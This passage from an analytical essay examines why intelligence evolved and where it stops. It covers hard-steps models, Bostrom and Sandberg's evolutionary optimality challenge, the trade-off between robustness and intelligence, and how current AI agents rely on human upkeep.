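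Moderate intelligence is much more common. Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment by the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens worked out that they could pull up some string with the beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat. They had probably inherited each movement, but not the sequence. Octopuses also use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. Similar abilities therefore evolved separately in birds, mammals and molluscs. Their shared ancestor may already have had nerve cells that were easy to build on, so these cases may not be entirely independent. Even so, selection has favoured moderate intelligence several times, under very different conditions.

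### Hard steps and the position of the observer

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the late appearance of humans to argue that intelligent life is very unlikely. The Earth was about 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion in all. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, because the pace of evolution has no direct connection to the lifetime of a star. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than 10 billion years to evolve, and that it evolved sooner on Earth by luck.

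Carter attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets where life completes them all, it does so on average after n/(n + 1) of the available time. With one hard step, the average arrival is halfway through. Researchers now expect the Earth to become uninhabitable much sooner than Carter assumed, in about 1 to 1.9 billion years. Humans therefore arrived 70 to 80 percent of the way through the available time, which fits three or four hard steps better.

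This reasoning relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some places contain observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. The existence of humans therefore cannot by itself show that evolving them was easy. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because humans could have existed without them. Shulman concludes in a presentation that intelligence like theirs is relatively easy to evolve from a worm with a simple nervous system. But the step from there to human intelligence could still be hard, or the worm could have been an unusually lucky starting point.

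The selection effect also makes the timing of hard steps misleading. Yudkowsky imagines many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when each lock usually takes much longer than five hours. The few who succeed tend to have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one lock is normally ten times harder than another. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history. On this reasoning, the few million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens* are too short to contain one.

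Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, nevertheless conjecture that language and the genetic code were two exceptionally hard thresholds. Each required both a code and something to interpret it, and neither is useful without the other. The timing of language counts against treating it as a hard step in Carter's sense. If apes needed extraordinary luck to develop language and had a billion years left to do it, the chance of it happening in the first 5 million would be about 0.5 percent. The chance is higher if earlier primates, or other clever animals, could also have taken the step.

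Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, journal version 2025) that there may have been no hard steps. Humans need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of the Earth's history. An open fire needs about 88 percent of today's level. So nothing like a human could have lived during most of the billions of years that Mayr counted, however useful a large brain might have been.

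Mills and colleagues also explain how a probable event can look unique:

- Other lineages may have made the same innovation and left no trace. One plant-like amoeba acquired its own light-gathering structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. It has only three known species, and if they had died out early, nobody would know.
- The first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept others out.
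- A successful lineage may have changed the world so much that nothing could take the same route again.

Humans may have "pulled up the ladder" behind them in this way. Neanderthals and Denisovans lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, and researchers still debate whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction. These close relatives show that humans have not always been the only highly intelligent species. They are not evidence that such intelligence evolved from scratch several times, because they and *Homo sapiens* inherited much of it from the same ancestors.

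Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) reports that their criticism has reduced the impact of "Grabby Aliens", a well-known model of alien life.

On either account, the rarity of high intelligence doesn't show that it would have been a net disadvantage to the species that lack it. If Carter was right, it is rare because so few lineages ever complete the steps to it. If Mills and colleagues are right, for most of Earth's history the air was unsuitable for it, and humans may since have shut out their competitors. The hungry fly larvae and the brainless adult barnacles are better evidence for the sceptics than the small number of intelligent species.

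### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that if each improvement in our ancestors' brains had been worth much less than the last, brain evolution should have slowed sharply, but it did not. He takes this as evidence that a machine able to redesign itself could also keep making large gains.

Yudkowsky argues that selection should adjust a body until another unit of energy would add about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system or anywhere else. If a mutation then improves the brain's wiring so that the same thinking takes less energy, an animal that already thinks as well as it needs to should evolve a smaller brain. Yet human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees', so Yudkowsky infers that more thinking continued to bring substantial benefits.

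The table shows an invented case in which new wiring doubles the thinking each unit of energy supports. It lists the fitness gained from each successive unit of energy the brain uses. A unit used anywhere else in the body would add 5 to fitness.

| Energy for the brain | Steeply falling returns, old wiring | Steeply falling returns, new wiring | Gently falling returns, old wiring | Gently falling returns, new wiring |
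|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 12 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| Second unit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Third unit | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Fourth unit | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Fifth unit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With the old wiring, the brain should get three units whether returns fall steeply or gently. After the improvement, it should get two if they fall steeply and four if they fall gently. A growing brain is therefore evidence against steeply falling returns, but it is compatible with returns that diminish with every added unit.

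Yudkowsky also uses the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06 percent chance and takes about 87,500 generations, or more than 2 million years at 25 years per generation. The human brain could hardly have evolved as fast as it did through improvements that small, so later improvements must still have brought worthwhile gains in fitness.

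However, a small gain in cognitive ability can produce a large gain in fitness. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, a male who is only slightly better than his rivals can win many more mates, so small cognitive improvements could spread quickly even if each was smaller than the last. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of sexual selection would weaken his argument, because a machine gets no outsized reward for being slightly better at an engineering problem. He also accepts that selection probably focused more and more on brains as our ancestors came to compete by thinking, in which case steady cognitive progress might have required increasing selection pressure.

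He offers the lack of close competitors as further evidence. If each step were harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up, as with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But the Neanderthals were close competitors, and their brains may have been larger than ours. If humans eliminated them, today's gap is weak evidence about how difficult each step was.

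Another problem is that humans are the obvious example because their brains grew so much, so returns to intelligence probably stayed unusually high in their lineage. The ancestors of oysters would give a very different impression. Even the human brain eventually stopped growing. Difficult births may be part of the reason, but Yudkowsky points out that some people with larger than average heads were born without killing their mothers, and concludes that recent selection for larger brains has not been strong. The human record is therefore good evidence that intelligence can bring substantial returns for a few million years in a favourable lineage, but much weaker evidence that the same holds for other agents or that returns would remain high beyond the human level.

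### Four measures of success

Whether the human brain was worthwhile also depends on what we mean by success. If we measure success by population, microbes are far more successful than humans. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells and 10¹⁹ insects, or more than a billion insects for every person.

Humans rank higher by biomass, the total weight of living matter. Schultheiss and colleagues calculated in 2022 that ants have only about a fifth of the biomass of humans. An older estimate, cited by Shulman and Bostrom, had put ants higher, at 15 to 20 percent of the biomass of all land animals. Bacteria and plants far outweigh both humans and ants.

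Humans have not lasted long so far. More than 99 percent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, according to *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), including every human species but ours. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while cyanobacteria have kept much the same form for billions of years. Comparing how long a form has lasted is fairer than comparing our species with a whole group, such as the much older turtles, because every living lineage goes back to the origin of life.

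Humans do best if success means control of the environment. Sagan put the chance of an asteroid impact that would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 2,000 per century, and only humans could see one coming and try to deflect it. Cyanobacteria changed the planet more than humans have, by adding oxygen to the air, but they did so without steering it towards any goal. The ability to steer events would help an agent with almost any goal, so control is the most relevant measure of success for the thesis about instrumental goals. It is also the measure furthest from what selection favoured. Our ancestors' brains had to help them eat, mate and raise children at the time, and the power to deflect an asteroid came far too late to explain why those brains evolved.

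## Bostrom and Sandberg's test for improving on evolution

Human brains evolved to help people eat, mate and raise children in conditions that have largely disappeared, so there may be room to improve them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for any such improvement, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. The challenge is to explain why, if the change would be so good, we have not already evolved to be that way. A satisfactory answer explains why selection left out a trait that would now make people better off. If there is no such answer, they suspect the change has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

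Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as a change that takes some part of a person beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new ability, such as sensing magnetic fields. An enhancement may be worthless. For example, few people would want to sweat more in hot weather. Their test concerns whether a change is likely to be worthwhile, meaning that it brings a net benefit.

In *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a 1997 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky quotes a blunter version of the idea: "All simple major enhancements of human intelligence are net evolutionary disadvantages." As the exchange makes clear, this means only that an enhanced person's genes would be less likely to spread, not that there is a limit to how intelligent a person could become.

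Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a great engineer and ask when a much worse engineer could still improve the work. The first answer to the challenge is that the trade-offs have changed. Someone who could never design a car can fit tyres for icy roads, because the car now has to run in new conditions. The second is that evolution's standard differs from ours. The same person could turn a BMW into a crude rain collector, because they want something its designers did not. The third is that evolution could not reach the design. Someone with a new tool may manage what a better engineer without it could not.

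### Trade-offs that have changed

Our ancestors were often short of food, and a larger brain needs a lot of energy. A newborn's brain uses about 60 percent of the baby's energy, and faster brain growth would have demanded even more from the mother. The birth canal, which upright walking keeps narrow, also limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have plentiful food and access to caesareans. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that a treatment could pass the test if it moderately increased brain growth in the womb, slightly prolonged it in infancy or gave people more mental energy.

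In the invented case below, a larger brain brings a benefit of 5, before we subtract the disadvantages of needing more food and making birth harder.

| Conditions | Cost of food | Cost at birth | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce food, no caesareans | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Scarce food, caesareans | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plentiful food, no caesareans | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Plentiful food, caesareans | 1 | 1 | 3 |

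The larger brain would have been a net loss for our ancestors but is a net gain for someone with plenty of food and a hospital nearby. If it also makes seizures more likely, an uncounted harm of 4, then it is a net loss of 1 even in the best conditions. Our ancestors would not have evolved it in either case, so finding one harm that has shrunk does not rule out another that remains. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that a trait may be missing for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, but they treat one good explanation as enough to answer the challenge. They still want clinical trials of the treatment.

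An appeal to changed trade-offs needs evidence that the cost held the trait back, that it has since fallen, and that more of the trait would help. The evidence that birth limited brain size is doubtful, since Yudkowsky's point about babies with large heads suggests that the birth canal was not the main limit. The benefit of larger brains is uncertain too. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a revised version of their paper, gives about 0.4. Squared, these figures mean that brain size accounts for only 11 to 16 percent of the variation in ability, and a correlation can't show that enlarging a particular brain would improve its ability.

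New demands can also change a trade-off. People have been writing for only about 5,500 years, or 220 generations, and for most of that time few could read. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater aptitude for symbols might now be worth having even if it left less of the brain for smell or for navigating by landmarks. Our ancestors had to watch for predators, while an office worker may have to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) can improve sustained focus at the expense of awareness of one's surroundings.

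Sleep is a harder case because researchers poorly understand some of its functions. If it served only to save energy, plentiful food would make it less necessary, and people could safely use caffeine or modafinil to do without some of it. Because sleep has other functions, Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (Brauner, 2019) cites coffee and iodine supplements as enhancements that seem to have worked. Bostrom and Sandberg can accept coffee, since they allow a long record of successful use to make up for a missing explanation. Iodine is a weaker example because it mainly helps people whose diet lacks it.

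### Standards that differ

Contraceptives let people have sex without having children. Many people want this, but selection would have worked against it, which explains why humans have no natural way to turn their fertility on and off.

More intelligence could pass the test in the same way if it helped people achieve their own aims while reducing the number of children they had. Friedman, in *Why isn’t Everyone a Genius?*, suggests that it does. People enjoy sex and the company of children because that enjoyment led their ancestors to reproduce, but they can now use contraception, or keep a cat instead of having a child. Friedman thinks that more intelligent people are more likely to notice the conflict between a long, happy life and a large family, and to act on it.

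In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied 409,629 British people using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The pattern reversed among older parents and after the researchers allowed for age at first birth. They relate the pattern to the economics of having children, since people with higher wages can afford more children but give up more income when they take time to raise them. This can happen without anyone noticing a conflict with their genes, so the data support Friedman's prediction better than his explanation.

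The pattern is not universal. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that the relationship between education and number of children was opposite in men and women. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes the evidence on education and income as conflicting. Modern birth rates also can't explain why our ancestors did not become cleverer, because our ancestors did not have the contraceptive pill.

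Anyone who appeals to different standards therefore has to identify how the extra ability would have reduced fitness in ancestral conditions and show that people would accept that effect. Bostrom and colleagues mention mice that researchers engineered to have better memories, but that were also more sensitive to pain. Some people would accept having fewer children in exchange for a better memory, but hardly anyone would accept a lifetime of greater pain.

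### Designs that selection could not reach

The bird that needed a larger skull before a larger brain was stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes a design worse. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. A smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous infection, so selection may preserve an organ that people would be better off without, although a surgeon can remove it all at once.

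Genes that affect the brain can cause a similar problem. The ApoE ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. Selection acts on the combined effect. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving people the variant early in life and silencing it later. To justify this, researchers would have to show that the good and bad effects can be separated, and that people don't need the variant for anything else in old age.

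Escaping a local optimum does not always mean adding intelligence. Peacocks would probably be better off if they all had shorter tails, but a single short-tailed peacock would fail to attract a mate. The two males who competed for six matings were in the same position, and both would have gained if they had both had smaller brains.

A helpful mutation may also need more time to spread. Suppose that each copy raises fitness by a fraction s, and that the mutation starts at a frequency p. It reaches a frequency of one half after about

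ln((1 − p) / p) / s

generations. If it starts at 0.01 percent, the logarithm is about 9.2. An advantage of 0.1 percent then takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, while an advantage of 10 percent takes only 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive mutation, which helps only people who inherit two copies, but the figures fit one that helps in a single copy. A recessive mutation with the smaller advantage would need about 10 million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

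Slow spread can therefore explain why people lack a gene variant that is recent or only slightly useful, but it hardly explains why they lack an old one that brings large benefits in a single copy. Only about 35 percent of adults keep producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, because selection has favoured this for no more than 5,000 to 10,000 years. Other adults can take lactase in pills. A mutation that made reading easier and raised fitness by 1 percent would need 920 generations to spread, about four times as long as writing has existed.

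For cognition, the best evidence would be a variant that improves it and is still spreading. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used ancient DNA to look for variants that had steadily become more common. According to a summary on an IQ-testing forum, the variants that spread over the past 10,000 years include some found today in more intelligent people. But these may have spread for reasons other than intelligence, since one variant can affect many traits.

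Living tissue also has physical limits. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal has a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip in its head. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that evolution must also have been unable to produce the same effect in another way. A chip that stored more memories would not pass just because evolution can't make chips, since a brain might also store more by growing more nerve cells, and the test would require an explanation of why it had not. A chip that depended on very fast signals is more likely to pass, because even the fastest nerves carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, far slower than a wire can.

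### When evolution's verdict should stand

When nobody can explain why a trait is missing, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution unless long experience or animal experiments show that the change works. If there are several plausible but incompatible explanations, people have to weigh the risks as they would in any gamble. If the relevant history is well understood and none of the three answers applies, the change will probably fail or backfire.

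A treatment that permanently removed the ability to feel pain would fail the test. Someone might propose it as a cognitive enhancement, because pain makes it hard to concentrate. But knives, fires and infected teeth still injure people, so the trade-off has not changed enough. People want to avoid such injuries for their own sake, and evolution also selects against them, so the two standards agree. Evolution could also have produced this trait, because mutations in a single gene can leave a person unable to feel pain. People born this way often injure themselves badly without noticing.

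This verdict applies only to the complete and permanent change. An anaesthetic during an operation passes the test because a surgeon is there to protect the patient. Relief from chronic pain may pass too, if the pain no longer warns of anything.

### Why intelligence varies and stops short of the maximum

Friedman asks why everybody isn't very intelligent if some people are. Besides the conflict over children, he suggests that greater intelligence may have biological drawbacks, such as needing more food, raising the risk of cancer or speeding up ageing. Selection would then stop short of maximum intelligence, as it does with the beetles' shells. He has no measurements of these effects.

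Another of his explanations is that a high-performance brain may be hard to build. A sports car is fast but often needs repair, because more of its parts have to be exactly right. Suppose that each part of a brain has a 99 percent chance of developing correctly and that one faulty part ruins the whole. A brain with 20 parts then works 82 percent of the time, and one with 200 parts works 13 percent of the time. The complex brain is the better bet only if a working one is worth more than six times as much as a working simple one. A racing team accepts frequent repairs because being slightly faster can win a race, while Honda builds its family cars to be reliable.

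These difficulties can also explain why people differ, since the same ambitious design will succeed in some and go wrong in others. Friedman's other explanation is that the value of an ability depends on how many others have it. A tall giraffe gains a lot when all the others are short, because it has the high leaves to itself. As tall giraffes become common, they eat more of those leaves, until being tall gives no net advantage.

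Suppose only clever people can solve certain problems in a village. Solving them brings in 60 units of food a year, which the clever people share equally, but each needs 3 extra units a year to be clever. If ten people are clever, each receives 6 units and comes out 3 ahead. If twenty are clever, each receives 3 and does no better than anyone else. Selection stops favouring cleverness at that point, even if the village has 200 people. The same applies to agents with other goals. For example, the thousandth forecaster in a town may add nothing to what the first 999 have worked out.

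One of Friedman's readers objected that humans are not in such a balance, because our ancestors' brains have been growing for at least three million years. But that growth stopped tens of thousands of years ago, which fits a balance at least as well.

Some genetic variants that lower intelligence may have no hidden benefit. *How Natural Tradeoff And Failure Components?*, a 2026 post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, separates trade-offs from plain failures. It describes research that found two components in the genetic risk of schizophrenia, one shared with bipolar disorder and associated with more education, and the other associated with lower IQ. Alexander thinks the second probably consists of harmful mutations with no compensating advantage. Repairing such mutations would easily pass Bostrom and Sandberg's test, because selection already tends to remove them but new ones keep arising.

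### A machine with no skull, metabolism or childhood

A designed agent escapes some of the costs that limited animal brains, but others return in a different form.

| Cost for an animal | Counterpart for a designed agent | What happens to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A large head at birth | None | Vanishes |
| Fewer offspring | None, unless its goal requires copies of itself | Usually vanishes |
| Food for the brain | Electricity and cooling | Returns as energy |
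| Tissue that could have been gut or muscle | Processors and memory | Returns as hardware |
| A long childhood | Time spent on training and calculation | Returns as delay |
| Mistakes while learning | Wrong predictions and failed trials | Returns as error |
| Genes with several effects | Upgrades that damage other skills or change goals | Unknown |
| Sleep | Perhaps time to reorganise what it has learned | Unknown |

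The drawbacks that return are greatest for a machine with a small battery and no other machines to share its learning with. Whether upgrades have unwanted side effects depends on how the machine works. If its parts are separate, designers may be able to replace one safely, but a single network that performs many tasks may lose some skills as it gains others.

Of the drawbacks of a complex brain, the difficulty of building one changes most when a designer replaces evolution. An animal that develops badly has usually lost its only chance to reproduce, but a designer can build ten machines, discard the nine that don't work and copy the tenth. A design that succeeds only 13 percent of the time might therefore be acceptable in a factory, though it would be a poor way for an animal to produce offspring. This advantage depends on recognising the failures, because if the designer copies a machine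 with a hidden fault, every copy will have it.

As in the 2011 dispute, anyone who appeals to a machine's different final goal has to show that extra intelligence helps more with that goal than it did with reproduction. Extra intelligence may be less useful to a machine that keeps a warehouse at a steady temperature than to a fox.

We can also ask why the machine's designers left out an upgrade if it is so good. Perhaps processors have become cheaper since the machine was built, or the designers wanted an inexpensive tool that was good enough, or they did not know how to do better. *Towards an engineering theory of evolution* describes engineered organisms as products of both natural selection, which acts on reproduction, and a design process, which acts on usefulness. A machine that does not reproduce has been through only the design process, so its level of intelligence is evidence about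 its designers' budget, aims and skill.

### Specifying and measuring the changed condition

The philosophers Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking evolution's chains*, argue that the test gives evolution too much credit because it assumes selection has shaped traits nearly as well as possible. They add that a trait's history can be a misleading guide to the effects of changing it, and they would instead study how causes operate in a developing body. According to *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, Powell and Buchanan list a dozen deficiencies in the evolutionary process. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is a search for such deficiencies, and that overrating evolution would only produce more false alarms.

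That reply addresses only good changes that the test makes look suspicious. The more serious problem is that the test can also make bad changes look safe. Suppose a company sells a pill that prevents people from forgetting anything. It could say that our ancestors lacked the food to support such a memory, that people with perfect memories would have brooded on old quarrels and had fewer children, or that the trait required several mutations at once. Each explanation would meet the test's challenge. Unless somebody specifies the changed condition and measures its effect, people can use the test to justify any departure from evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg say that people should feel encouraged when all the plausible explanations favour a change, but that is weak support when favourable explanations are so easy to invent.

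Mery's work on fruit flies is an example of better evidence. The relevant condition was food, and Mery measured how much yeast it took to remove the larvae's handicap. The selected flies still died younger, so plentiful food for the larvae did not remove every drawback.

The fact that a machine has no skull identifies a changed condition, but it doesn't show that the skull kept brains from growing. Experimenters could run a fairer test by giving identical machines the same goal, energy and time, and letting half of them use a tenth of that energy and time to improve their predictions. If these machines achieved more than the others on mains power but less on a small battery, the experimenters would know that the energy supply mattered, and roughly how much. They would also have to run the machines long enough to see which ones broke down, since a day's trial would not have revealed that the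 flies died early.

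## Robustness and autonomy in organisms and in designed minds

A machine that predicts well but soon breaks down achieves little. Organisms have to keep themselves working largely on their own. A hedgehog finds beetles to eat, heals after a dog bites it, fights off infections and raises young. A chess program can play brilliantly without doing any of this because people maintain and copy it.

Spare parts and repair help organisms tolerate damage. Suppose an animal has two kidneys but needs only one, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is only 1 percent. But if one fails and the body can't repair it, the animal starts the next year without a spare. Even two healthy kidneys give no protection against a poison that destroys both. Reproduction protects the lineage, which can outlast all its members.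 Adult mayflies usually live for a few days at most, yet mayflies have existed for about 300 million years.

Autonomy in the weaker sense is a separate ability, that of acting without supervision. *Artificial Evolution* (1997) describes an autonomous system as one that acts in the world on its own, with no hidden wires or radio links to an operator. The robot lawnmower fits this description.

### How much survival is worth

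Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each day of failing permanently, and its project produces nothing unless the agent is still working after 100 days. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Armour that halves the daily risk raises the chance to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If the agent instead put the same resources into a smarter plan that left the risk unchanged, the project would have to produce about 66 percent more when the agent survives to match the armour.

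| Length of project | Survival at 1% daily risk | Survival at 0.5% daily risk | Yield a smarter plan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90% | 95% | 1.05 times the original |
| 100 days | 37% | 61% | 1.66 times |
| 1,000 days | 0.004% | 0.7% | About 154 times |

In the earlier example of study and the machine, an agent with plenty of time had more reason to improve itself. The table shows that robustness also becomes more valuable as a project gets longer, and that its value rises very steeply if all the reward comes at the end. If the agent earned the same amount on every day it survived, the armour would raise its expected earnings over 100 days by only about 25 percent. Armour also has diminishing returns. Halving the daily risk again, to 0.25 percent, raises the chance of lasting 100 days to about 78 percent, and a smarter plan could match that gain by yielding 29 percent more.

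But intelligence can also lower the risk. Suppose the agent works on a mountain where storms cause half of all fatal failures, and better forecasting would let it always shelter in time. Forecasting then halves the daily risk, just as the armour does. If it also lets the agent get 10 percent more done, it is the better choice. If storms cause only a tenth of the failures, forecasting reduces the daily risk to 0.9 percent and raises the chance of survival to about 40 percent. An agent with forecasting would then have to get about 50 percent more done to match one with armour.

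The protection an agent gets from intelligence depends on how many dangers it can foresee and whether it can do anything about them. A robot that predicts its battery will fail next week gains nothing unless it can replace the battery or persuade someone else to. Robustness can also make intelligence more valuable, as longer lives did for hunter-gatherers.

### Brooks on evolution's timetable

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues from the history of life that surviving in a changing environment is much harder to achieve than reasoning. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago, and early humans 2.5 million years ago. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge has existed for only a few centuries. Brooks infers that language,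 problem solving and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings, stay alive and reproduce.

Brooks's robots followed this order. Allen, the earliest, had one layer of control to avoid hitting things, a second to wander, and a third to head for distant places. Tom and Jerry were toy cars that could avoid obstacles, roam and chase moving objects, using a control program that fitted on a single simple chip. Unlike most AI programs of the time, none of these robots planned by manipulating symbols. They were still far from self-sufficient. Allen's program ran on a separate computer, and Herbert, a later robot, used slow processors partly to save its batteries. Brooks (1993), in *Physical Artificial Life*, describes the goal as machines that could survive for months without human interference.

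Brooks considers another reading of the same dates, in which symbols may have been the key invention because progress became fast once animals had them. If so, AI researchers could start with symbols and skip everything before. He answers that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, because symbols are of little use unless they match what a robot's sensors and motors can do. That was a fair point about mobile robots in 1990, but it applies less to systems that don't have to move around.

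The timetable is a poor measure of difficulty because the wait for an innovation also depends on the number of births. If an innovation depends on a mutation that occurs once in a trillion births, bacteria with a trillion births a day will wait about a day for it on average, while apes with 10,000 births a year will wait 100 million years. The successful lockpickers' times were also a poor guide to how hard each lock was.

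By Brooks's own dates, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years of evolution passed before the first fish. Single cells can sense and swim, but animals did not spend that time slowly perfecting eyes and legs. Too little oxygen in the air may explain some of the delay.

Self-maintenance had to evolve before reasoning in any lineage without helpers, because a creature that reasoned well but could not feed itself would have left no young. Natural selection does not produce traits in order of importance, so this sequence does not show which mattered more. A house's foundations are also laid before its roof, but that doesn't make them harder to build or more valuable to the people who live there. Evolved reasoning depended on self-maintenance, but a designed agent can depend on people to maintain it.

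### Birds, dragonflies and aircraft

Flight allows a more direct comparison between evolution and design. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), XiXiDu argued that artificial flight had never come close to the energy efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds or insects. XiXiDu thought that even if engineers had a perfect design for everything about an artificial dragonfly except how it flies, they could not build one that would displace real dragonflies by flying better. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, and a Boeing 747 freighter can take off at almost double its empty weight, but the 747 can't pick up cargo from a mountainside or the sea.

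Commenters objected that small things are stronger for their weight whoever designs them. If an animal becomes k times as long and keeps the same shape, its weight is multiplied by k³. The strength of its muscles and legs depends on their cross-section, which is multiplied by only k², so its strength relative to its weight falls to 1/k of what it was. An ant that can lift 20 times its own weight could lift only 2 percent of it if the ant were 1,000 times as long. It would collapse, and it would suffocate because its surface would have grown much less than its volume.

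This objection favours the aircraft. Despite the disadvantage of its greater size, the 747 carries fuel and cargo weighing almost as much as the empty plane, a larger proportion than the eagle can carry. Another commenter added that cars, trains and boats carry people faster and for longer than any animal can travel. XiXiDu's point about manoeuvrability still holds, because scaling doesn't explain why engineers had failed to match a dragonfly at its own size.

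Neither the eagle nor the aircraft is better in every way. The eagle turns sharply, catches its own food, heals and reproduces. The aircraft is much faster and carries more, but it needs runways, fuel tankers and mechanics. Its designers had no reason to make it reproduce. People used their intelligence to build the aircraft and the system that maintains it, and so achieved some of their goals without giving the machine a bird's autonomy.

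### AI systems that reason but do not maintain themselves

AI systems in late 2026 separate cognition from self-maintenance even more sharply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an example from September, when OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents solved it with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. They depended on people to make their chips and to power, cool and repair the buildings they ran in.

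These systems can also do long tasks without supervision. The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

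The 27 hours are the time a human expert would need for the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a model may finish much sooner. A 50 percent success rate is also not very robust. If a model's fatal mistakes came at a constant rate, an even chance of completing a 27-hour task would imply a 99 percent chance only on tasks of less than half an hour. Real mistakes need not follow that pattern, but the calculation shows that a model with a long time horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks. A time horizon also doesn't measure upkeep, since people keep the computers running during the test.

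The models do worse when the answer is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how well the company's agents do some of the work that AI systems depend on. It estimates that in October, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. Launching training runs and writing serving code are roughly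 the software equivalents of reproduction and self-maintenance. Even agents that always succeeded at both would still depend on people for chips and power.

The theorem-proving systems are evidence against the order that Brooks recommended, because they learned to reason largely from text and never had to find food or avoid a predator. A defender of Brooks could answer that people with bodies wrote the text and had already connected their words to the world, so the systems acquired that connection second-hand. The systems also don't settle whether reasoning is easier to build than self-maintenance, because companies have had much more reason to sell machines that answer questions than machines that look after themselves.

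The adult *Sacculina* barnacle can live without a brain because a crab feeds and moves it. An AI system that people power and repair can do without almost everything except cognition. Whether more intelligence is worthwhile therefore depends not only on having a provider, but also on what the provider supplies and what is left for the agent to do.

### Being able to survive and wanting to

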